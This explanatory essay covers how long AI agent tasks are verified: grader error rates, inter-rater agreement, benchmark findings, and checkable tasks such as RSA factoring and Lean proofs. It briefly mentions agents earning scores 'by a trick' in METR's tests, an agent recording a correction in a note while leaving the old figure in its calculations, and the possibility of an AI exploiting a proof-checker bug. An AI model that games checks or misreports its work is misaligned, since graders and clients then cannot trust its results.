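# Judging whether long professional tasks were done correctly, and why it takes domain expertise

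## What it means to check a long piece of work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, reading files, running code, searching the web and choosing its next action based on the results. Agents now attempt work that would take a skilled person days. Someone then has to check whether the result is correct, and checking work of that length can be a demanding job in itself.

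Checking arithmetic is easy. If a pupil multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 408, the teacher only has to compare the answer with the key. She doesn't have to judge the pupil's method, and another teacher or a short program using the same key would reach the same result.

An investor is thinking of buying a small furniture maker and asks an analyst what the company is worth. The analyst gets a one-page brief and a folder containing three years of accounts, a lease, a loan agreement and a list of customers. Five days later she delivers a spreadsheet and a ten-page memo, with a valuation of 4.4 million euros. There is no answer key to check that figure against. The investor can see that the columns add up and that the memo reads well, but the figure depends on dozens of smaller decisions about which income will recur and which costs will rise, and a mistake in any of them may not be visible in the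 final result. Another competent analyst might have arrived at 4.1 million by equally sound reasoning.

The valuation is a long-horizon task, meaning one with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. The dependence matters as much as the length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Dependence also affects checking, because a mistake on the analyst's first day carries into everything she does afterwards, instead of affecting a single answer as it would in the maths problems.

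### Specifications, verifiers and their errors

A specification is a formal or informal statement of what a correct result must satisfy. For a program that sorts numbers, it can be one line of logic requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. For the furniture maker, it is the investor's page of instructions.

A verifier is a program, person or AI model that judges a result. For example, a script that checks whether the balance sheet balances in every forecast year is a narrow verifier. An expert grader is a human verifier who works in the task's field, such as a second valuation analyst who checks the memo against the accounts. A model grader is an AI model used as a verifier. Researchers often call it an LLM (large language model) judge. An investor could use one by giving a model the memo, the source files and a list of criteria, and asking it to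 score the memo on each criterion.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes real cases of grading by people and by AI models. METR's researchers scored evaluations that AI models had designed for them and considered none useful. In another test, AI models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

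Many verdicts combine automated and human checks. When METR tests software agents, it scores the tasks with programs, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have earned its score by a trick. Several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide the final scores.

Verifiers also differ in what they check. An outcome check covers only the finished result. In the valuation example, the second analyst opens the spreadsheet and the memo and judges whether the valuation is sound. A process check covers the steps or intermediate products that led to the result, such as the table in which her colleague separated recurring income from one-off receipts. When an AI agent did the work, a process check can include reading a log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran.

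A false pass is a verdict of "correct" on unacceptable work. Suppose the furniture maker received an insurance payout after a fire, and the analyst counted it as income that will return every year. The script passes the valuation, which is far too high, because the balance sheet still balances. A false rejection is a verdict of "incorrect" on acceptable work. It happens if an answer key lists 4.1 million and a program rejects the memo at 4.4 million, although the whole difference comes from a defensible discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future income to get its value today.

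"False pass rate" can mean two different numbers. Suppose a verifier checks 100 valuations, of which 90 are acceptable and 10 are not, and it passes 85 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. It has passed 50% of the bad valuations, but only 5 of the 90 valuations it passed, about 6%, are bad. The 50% figure describes the verifier, while the 6% figure also depends on how much bad work came in. A client holding a passed valuation cares about the 6%.

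### Who needs the verdict

Evaluators have to judge whether a model's work is correct in order to measure what the model can do. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks, as part of an assessment of whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to measured capabilities. Evaluators who repeatedly pass incorrect work will overestimate a model, and they may miss a capability that calls for precautions if they repeatedly reject correct work.

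Developers also use the verdict to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. According to Newsroom America, this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Errors in the reward can affect the model's behaviour as well as its reported results. If the verifier keeps passing valuations that include the insurance payout, training will reinforce that mistake.

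A client with a single deliverable must accept it, send it back or pay somebody to redo it. Average scores on public tests are a poor substitute for looking at the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its daily business, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

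The three groups can reasonably want different verifiers. An evaluator or a developer needs many cheap verdicts, and can tolerate scattered errors more easily than errors that all go in the same direction. The investor needs only one verdict, but a false pass could cost her a large part of 4.4 million euros, so it may be worth paying an expert for several days of work.

### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks in hours of skilled human work, not how long the model runs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

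Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, worked with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some took seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A typical eight-hour task was to rewrite parts of a program for testing trading strategies so that it ran thirty times faster and still did everything it did before. Skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. The researchers reduced every attempt to success or failure; where a task had a continuous score, they set a threshold that represented human performance. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent:

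P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its argument is zero. The argument is zero when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Human time is an imperfect measure of a task's difficulty, partly because it depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared people making changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks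 and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The 50% in the definition is awkward for a client because a model fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon. These failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model to see whether its answer changes is therefore a weak check, since it will fail many tasks every time. Requiring more reliability also shortens the horizon.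 Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks which models of that period completed with 80% probability were four to six times shorter than those they completed with 50%.

### Agreement between graders

An investor who doubts her analyst's valuation can ask a second expert to review it, and perhaps a third to review the second's verdict. Without an answer key, often the only way to check a grader's verdict is to compare it with another grader's. Inter-rater agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same work.

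The raw percentage flatters graders, because two people who pass most of what they see will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which bears the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of cases in which the two graders gave the same verdict. The expected agreement p_e is the share in which they would give the same verdict if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random.

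Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 valuations. Each passes 70 of them, and they agree on 80.

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 60 | 10 |
| First expert fails | 10 | 20 |

By chance alone, both experts would pass a valuation with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. This means the experts' agreement exceeded chance by 22 of a possible 42 percentage points. A kappa of 1 means the graders always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

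The correction can be large. If agreement stays at 80% but each expert passes 90 of the 100 valuations, expected agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. The low figure is fair because each expert rejected ten valuations, but they rejected none of the same ones. Anyone relying on these experts to find the bad valuations would have reason to worry, despite the 80% agreement. Kappas from two sets of work with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

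Agreement between experts doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, since two experts with the same training may both overlook the insurance payout every time and still get a kappa of 1. Disagreement is more informative if every valuation has a single right verdict. One expert must then be wrong in each of the 20 cases where they split, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10%. But that is a strong assumption for long professional work. Where the investor's brief allows two readings, one expert may pass a valuation and the other fail it without either making a mistake, and the 20 disagreements then reflect the ambiguity of the brief.

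## Why "correct" becomes harder to define as tasks grow

The furniture maker's investor wrote one page of instructions for five days of work. Her analyst had to decide how many years to forecast, whether the landlord would renew the lease, and how much to trust the largest customer. Longer jobs involve more decisions like these, but their instructions don't necessarily get longer.

### Decisions left open

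Requests at work can be much shorter than a page. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring) that healthcare and finance professionals built from work they knew first-hand. The healthcare tasks would take a professional an estimated 13.6 hours on average, yet the average request has 49 words. The shortest is a single sentence asking for "a brief document" on a case for an upcoming M&M (morbidity and mortality conference), where clinicians review a case that went badly. The agent has to work out from a folder of files what the document should contain.

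*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by removing one or two details from each of a number of tasks with clear instructions. A missing detail could concern the goal (what to deliver), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which database to use) or the context (which "team" should get the report). With complete instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in one set within three attempts. It solved 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 73.7% and 80.6%, so much of the loss came from the missing information. The size of the drop partly reflects the design, because the researchers chose tasks the model could solve, and half the set had gaps that had made agents fail every time in trial runs.

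Removing a detail can also change what counts as correct. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent that returns every user fulfills the new request but fails against the old answer key. Pu and colleagues classed such cases as new tasks and left them out, but a grader of ordinary work can't always do that. If the client meant young adults but forgot to say so, a grader who knows this would fail the full list that a grader with only the request would pass.

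### Several acceptable results

An open decision often has more than one good answer. In one *EverydayBench* task (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a bag for full-day backpacking that costs less than $75. Many bags would do, so a grader using an answer key that listed only one would reject other good answers.

Huang and colleagues therefore judge each task by fixed criteria instead of a single correct answer. Their 77 tasks have an average of 7.6 criteria each. In one task, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studios to rent. The criteria require that the monthly costs add up and stay under the user's limit, and that each property's own listing page support the stated rent and availability date. Two agents can therefore recommend different studios and both pass. Programs check the arithmetic and the format. An AI model compares the agent's claims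 with the web pages the agent cites, and a model grader scores each part of the delivered work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5.

This avoids the single answer key, but someone still has to judge whether a recommendation is good. Two people independently checked whether web pages supported the agents' claims. Their agreement was 0.81 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. When two people scored the quality of the work on the five-point scale, their weighted kappa was 0.64. The comparison is rough because the samples and scales differ, but it fits the expectation that people agree more readily on facts than on quality.

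### Requirements nobody states

Another user in *EverydayBench* plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to short-term guests, and asks for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid renting out a whole home for short stays, the plan fails however strong the market is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible, but it lost points for not looking up the rules.

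Such omissions were common even among the four high-scoring systems that Huang and colleagues examined. The grader took points off 16.5% of the scored parts of the delivered work because of an unstated need. In slightly more than half of those cases, the model had come across the missing point while working but left it out of the files or put it where the user was unlikely to notice it.

A grader has to decide how far this duty extends. For each *EverydayBench* task, at least three people agreed on what the user would reasonably expect without saying so. Somebody moving from Florida to Minnesota, for instance, would need advice on preparing for the cold. The group did not hold agents responsible for personal preferences that a user had never expressed. Another group might draw the line elsewhere, which would make some previously acceptable work unacceptable. In professional work, many unstated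 requirements are duties that people in the field take for granted.

Sometimes the client's requirements aren't all written down. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI developer has to build another agent, and in some tasks it can learn part of the requirements only by interviewing a simulated client. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, some requirements emerge only after the assistant has produced intermediate work. The investor may likewise realize when she reads a draft that she wanted a price for the business without its building. A verifier that checks the work against her original page would then be using the wrong specification.

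### Criteria that conflict

In one *DAYJOB* request, someone is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund. The client wants them as soon as possible, and the sender asks whether there is any reason not to send them that day. There is, because somebody entered a share price in rand when the Bloomberg screen showed it in South African cents, which are worth a hundredth as much. As a result, a holding worth about $260,000 appeared to be worth $26 million.

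Here speed conflicts with accuracy, and the experts' rubric, the list of criteria used to grade the result, favours holding the reports until somebody corrects the price. A second conflict in the same task is harder to settle by ranking one goal above the other. The agent has to find every real error, but it also fails if it calls one particular correct price wrong. An agent that flags everything unusual would catch the mistake over cents and still fail. Explicit prohibitions like this make up 16% of the healthcare criteria and 8% of the finance criteria that Finley and colleagues published.

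They pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion, but they also report results under looser thresholds. Looser thresholds are risky too when all criteria count equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million overstatement and still give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, which is what the sender asked. If that were the only one of 20 criteria it missed, the attempt would pass at a 95% threshold.

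### Later steps that depend on earlier choices

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to how much can go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. How heavily later steps rely on earlier ones matters more, as with a mistake on the analyst's first day.

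*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 11 projects reconstructed from real materials with the help of 13 experts. The agents had to build on their own earlier files, including any mistakes in them. In a financial due diligence project, client feedback corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The model GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the later calculations. A grader who read only the note would conclude that the model had made the correction.

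Checking that the files agree won't always reveal a mistake, because they may all repeat it. In a *DAYJOB* task about a furniture retailer, xAI's Grok 4.6 relied on sales forecasts that added customers' returns in five stores instead of subtracting them. It then recommended borrowing to open a new store, calculating that debt would be 2.66 times earnings, below the lender's limit of 3. Subtracting the returns pushes the ratio above the limit. A grader who took the forecasts as given could accept the debt calculation, while one who checked them against the sales figures would reject the recommendation. Whether the calculation counts as correct depends on whether the grader also judges its inputs.

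All seven systems in *DeliverBench* scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the average of their individual subtasks. Errors carried over from earlier subtasks may not explain the whole gap, because the final score also covers whether the files agree with each other and whether the client could use the package as a whole. Still, the gap is good evidence that a project can be unacceptable even when its parts are acceptable.

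### Outcomes that come late and facts that change

Whether a retailer should open a new store depends partly on future events. Several years of trading might show that the store was a mistake, but the grader has to assess the advice now, and can judge only whether it followed from the evidence available. Even the eventual result would be an imperfect measure of the advice, because a store can lose money after sound advice or make money after careless advice.

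A project that seems to have succeeded can still fail later. The economist Albert O. Hirschman studied 11 development projects and argued that unexpected difficulties often lead managers to creative solutions that rescue a project. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) replies that several of the projects Hirschman had counted as successes turned into failures shortly after he finished his study, including a paper mill that became a disaster. A grader can't safely rely on the planners' own estimates in the meantime. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) draws on 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011 and finds that the typical project cost more and delivered less than its planners had estimated, so a grader who accepted such estimates would tend to pass too many plans.

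Other answers are correct when delivered but out of date by the time anyone checks them. Huang and colleagues judged the same set of agents' outputs three times against the live web pages the agents had cited. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. In the meantime, prices, review counts and available dates on the web had changed. When the researchers instead did new runs of three agents 30 days apart and judged each run promptly, they saw no systematic decline.

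When to check a result depends on what the verdict is for. *TOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use live tools such as maps and weather services, advises evaluators to check soon after completion, so that outside changes don't count against the agent. But someone about to rent a studio the agent recommended needs to know whether it is still available. For a valuation, the usual remedy is to state the date it applies to, so that a later reader can tell an analyst's mistake from a change in the market.

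### The arithmetic of many criteria

All of these causes add criteria to the list, and long lists are unforgiving if a result has to meet every item. *TOBench* writes the rule as a product. If a task has m criteria, and e is 1 for each criterion that the result meets and 0 for each that it fails, then

S = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_m

and a single zero makes S zero. If an agent meets each of n criteria with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 195, that gives 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%.

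The table shows how quickly this probability falls. Eight criteria is about the average in *EverydayBench*, and 48 is about the median for the healthcare tasks in *DAYJOB*.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 8 | All of 48 | All of 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 92% | 62% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The same calculation applies to the grader. A grader with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each of the 195 items will misjudge about two per project on average, and at least one in about 86% of projects. Under an all-or-nothing rule, these scattered errors produce many false rejections and very few false passes. If a project truly meets all 195 criteria, any error rejects it, so the false rejection rate is about 86%. If it truly fails exactly one criterion, it passes only when the grader misses that failure and judges the other 194 items correctly,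 which happens about 0.14% of the time.

An error rate of 1% is optimistic for criteria that call for judgment. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria. If each criterion has one right verdict, their average error rate was at least 5.2%. Liu and colleagues' model grader differed from experts on 32 of 478 verdicts, or 6.7%.

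The completion rate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the same number of errors falls in fewer projects, more projects have none. Suppose an agent misreads the brief in one project out of ten and misses 10% of the criteria there, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average miss rate is still 1%, but it completes about 90% of projects instead of 14%.

The *DAYJOB* results suggest that missed criteria cluster strongly within attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts. If its misses were independent and equally likely on each of 48 criteria, about 60% of attempts would have had at most one miss, and about 99% would have met at least nine-tenths of the criteria. The actual figures were 37.8% and 62.4%. Much of this clustering probably reflects differences between tasks, since an agent that misunderstands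 a hard case is likely to fail several related criteria at once.

Grading errors can also cluster, and they can cancel out in the totals. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model grader disagreed with human judgments on about 3.5% of 941 decisions across 50 tasks. With about 19 decisions per task, these disagreements would affect about half of the tasks if they were independent. Yet in one setting, human graders found that agents had met all the completion criteria in 28% of tasks, and two runs of the model grader gave 28% and 30%. A wrong verdict on one item doesn't change the result of a task that fails on another item, and a false pass on one task can offset a false rejection on another. The close totals are therefore less reassuring to a client who wants to know about one particular piece of work than to someone who wants to know the pass rate.

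Correlated errors between graders are more troublesome. If two graders each err independently on 1% of items, both will be wrong about the same item once in 10,000. If they err on the same items, both will be wrong once in 100, and the second grader adds nothing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports results from human rights cases that suggest this risk. When scoring how comprehensive the legal reasoning was, three model graders agreed with each other much more than three people did, with agreement coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09 respectively. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score. That average is itself a shaky standard, though, because the people agreed so little.

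### Harder to do and harder to judge

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), a benchmark published in December 2026, contains 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps. Programs inspect the final state of the applications, and other verifiers apply rubrics to the files the agent produced, using 195 criteria per project on average. No system completed an entire project, and the best model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal set-up and 38.5% with a harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work.

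These results mainly concern the agents' ability to do the work. With a success rate of 38.5% per subtask, an agent would finish fewer than one project in a hundred even if each had only five independent subtasks, so zero out of 32 is unsurprising. The more informative experiment tested some of the subtasks in isolation. Agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks inside the full projects, and a stricter standard can't explain the difference because the scoring criteria were identical. A plausible explanation is that inside a project the agent has to work from its own earlier mistakes.

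The more criteria a project has, the more accurate its grader must be. If a perfect agent attempted the 32 projects, a grader with independent errors on 1% of items would mark only four or five as complete. To recognise 90% of perfect projects, the grader could make no more than about one error in 1,850 verdicts. Programs that inspect an application's state may well be that accurate, but the human reviewers in *SLR-Eval* were far less accurate.

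People often merge the claim that long tasks are harder to do with the claim that they are harder to judge. The first claim has good support. Besides the *HandsOffBench* comparison, *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest of the same type. The researchers warn that length itself may not be the cause, because longer tasks may also need more searching or have stricter safety rules.

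The second claim holds less generally. Kwa and colleagues rated software tasks for "messiness" and found that longer tasks tended to be messier and that very few short ones were messy. But messiness covers 16 factors. According to the blog emptysqua.re, these include irreversible mistakes and attempts that use up limited resources, which make a task harder to do. Another factor, difficulty in measuring success, bears most directly on judging. The correlation with length therefore doesn't show how much harder judging becomes. There are also clear exceptions in both directions. A computer can quickly check some proofs that took months to find. People reached a kappa of only 0.64 on quality scores in *EverydayBench*, where Claude Opus 5.5 needed about seven minutes per task on average.

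A low pass rate can't by itself show whether the agent or the grader is at fault. If a project passes only when all 195 criteria are marked as met, an agent that meets each one 99% of the time will pass 14% of projects under a perfect grader. A perfect agent will also pass 14% if its grader is wrong on 1% of items. An evaluator who sees only the pass rate might retrain the agent when the fault lies with the grader. To check, she can give the same finished work to a second, more careful grader, ideally one that tends to make different mistakes. If the pass rate rises sharply, much of the problem was the first grader's errors.

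## Long tasks that can still be checked automatically

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to complete a computation that took about 30 years of processor time. A single multiplication shows that the result is correct. The furniture maker's valuation took five days and is much harder to check, so length alone can't explain why work is hard to judge.

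### Factoring large numbers

Weis had to find the two prime numbers whose product is RSA-896, a number with 270 decimal digits, or 896 binary digits. RSA is an encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product. The company founded by RSA's inventors began publishing such numbers as a public challenge in 1991.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit factors of the number in its title. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Those digits could match by chance, but multiplying the full factors shows whether their product is RSA-896. Long multiplication takes about 18,000 products of single digits, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

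Finding the factors is the long part. The usual method looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For example, 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91, so 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3)(10 + 3), or 7 × 13. When the target has hundreds of digits, nobody can find such a pair directly, so the software collects billions of partial relations and combines them.

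Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the slightly smaller RSA-260 sixteen days before Weis's result. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu's run collected 13.85 billion relations, used about 4,900 days of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and cost an estimated $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software.

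A mistake anywhere in those billions of relations could have ruined the result, but nobody has to inspect them, because the answer can be fully checked on its own. Lu at first posted only a 130-digit factor and a remark about "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* could not establish how he had done it, but it told readers how to confirm the answer by dividing RSA-260 by the number he had posted.

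The gap between factoring and checking also widens as the numbers grow. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048, a size now common in encryption, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Checking the factors by long multiplication would take only about five times as many single-digit products.

### How a proof checker works

To check a mathematical proof, a reader has to follow every step. A proof checker is a program that does this automatically. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what the author has already proved.

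Suppose an earlier theorem shows that any number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2, and the author wants to conclude that 12 is divisible by 2. The kernel applies the theorem to 12 and requires a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. The step passes if the author supplies that proof, but fails if the author instead supplies a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, even if the surrounding argument looks sensible. Lean, a widely used proof checker, and Rocq, an older one, both work this way.

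In August 2026 Claude used Lean to produce the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to put known mathematics into a form that Lean could check. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians had expected this to take several years. Claude took 11 days. The result has 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the software that organised the work.

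At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 18 working years to read the proof. Reading it would also be unreliable. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in the final proof, and a reviewer who misjudged one in 10,000 would misjudge about three. The kernel checks every theorem by the same rules, so a longer proof needs more computing time but doesn't make the verdict less certain.

The kernel itself could have a bug, which would be more worrying than a tired reviewer's mistake because an AI model might find and exploit it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people now raise this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs, and that a separate tool for validating the proofs is becoming standard. But the kernel is a single program, so specialists can examine it once for everyone who relies on it and don't have to repeat the work for each new proof.

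### Whether the formal statement means what its author intended

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody has to know whether it is the right statement. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A programmer who recorded a company's income and costs as natural numbers could therefore write a valid proof, which Lean would accept, that the company never makes a loss. A mathematician who checked only the proof would miss the problem, which an accountant would see at once in the definition of profit.

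Reading the statement of Fermat's theorem is quick, since it fits on one line and uses familiar ideas. Other statements are much longer. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, had Claude formalise results from a research paper. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The proof checker still reduced the experts' work, because the team found this audit significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

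AI models can also write the statements to be proved. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that chose properties to prove in three existing software projects, wrote the specifications and produced more than 1,200 checked theorems with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this kind of work as a way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

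The distinction between reporting a bug and claiming that a program is correct is sound. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the program and watching it fail, no matter who wrote the specification that led to it. A claim that the program is correct also depends on whether the 1,200 theorems cover everything that matters, which no one can determine by counting them.

### One property of 123 software libraries

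Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for instance to read a file format.

The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq to check. For one test program, the main property is roughly:

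for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors (such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data) and failed assertions (checks that programmers wrote into the code to stop it if something was wrong). Testing cannot establish that a program exits normally on every input, because trying all possible inputs of just ten bytes, at a billion a second, would take about 38 million years. A proof can cover all the inputs at once. For example, if a loop copies data into a reserved space, the proof only has to show that the writing position starts inside the space and that no pass through the loop can move it outside.

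While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a reserved area of memory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash property applies only to 239 specified entry points, the places where a test program feeds input to a library. It doesn't cover functions that those test programs never call, inputs of 64 MB or more, or programs that run several threads (streams of instructions) at once. It also assumes that a mathematical model of RISC-V chips and the Linux operating system matches the real ones. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes separate work on x86 chips, which are far more common than RISC-V chips but have instructions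 that are harder to model.

The largest gap in checking only that a program doesn't crash is that its output may be wrong. A library for reading invoices could return 425 when the file contained 42.5, exit normally, and still pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Almost any program can reasonably be expected not to crash, so a verifier can check for crashes with little knowledge of what the program is for, but correct output means something different for each library.

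When somebody has already written down what counts as correct, a proof can cover that too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common data compression method, conforms to the published standard. Engineers decided decades ago what counts as correct zlib data, so Claude could rely on their decisions.

### Rebuilding existing programs

An existing program can also serve as the specification. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an AI model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include bioinformatics tools and interpreters (programs that run code written in another language). Rein (2026) presents the early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

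The grading is simple for work of that size. The model can run the original program and read its documentation and some of the test cases. A script then feeds the same inputs to the original and the model's copy, and compares what they print. Epoch AI requires an exact match on every test case, with hundreds to thousands of cases per program. On average it hides 34% of the cases from the model, because a model that could see every test could store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a working program.

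This makes the tasks easy to grade, but they are still difficult. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model since superseded, led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600.

The check is precise because it defines "correct" as "the same as the original". A copy must reproduce any of the original's mistakes that the tests cover, and it fails if it words one error message more clearly. A client who wanted a better program would need a different specification. The tests also cover only a sample of what the program might have to do. Theorem's *lf-lean* project avoids this sampling problem for a narrower task, translating Rocq code into Lean. According to the project, a tool uses the original code to derive a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. AI models produced translations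 with accepted proofs for 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook, without anyone having to write a specification for each one.

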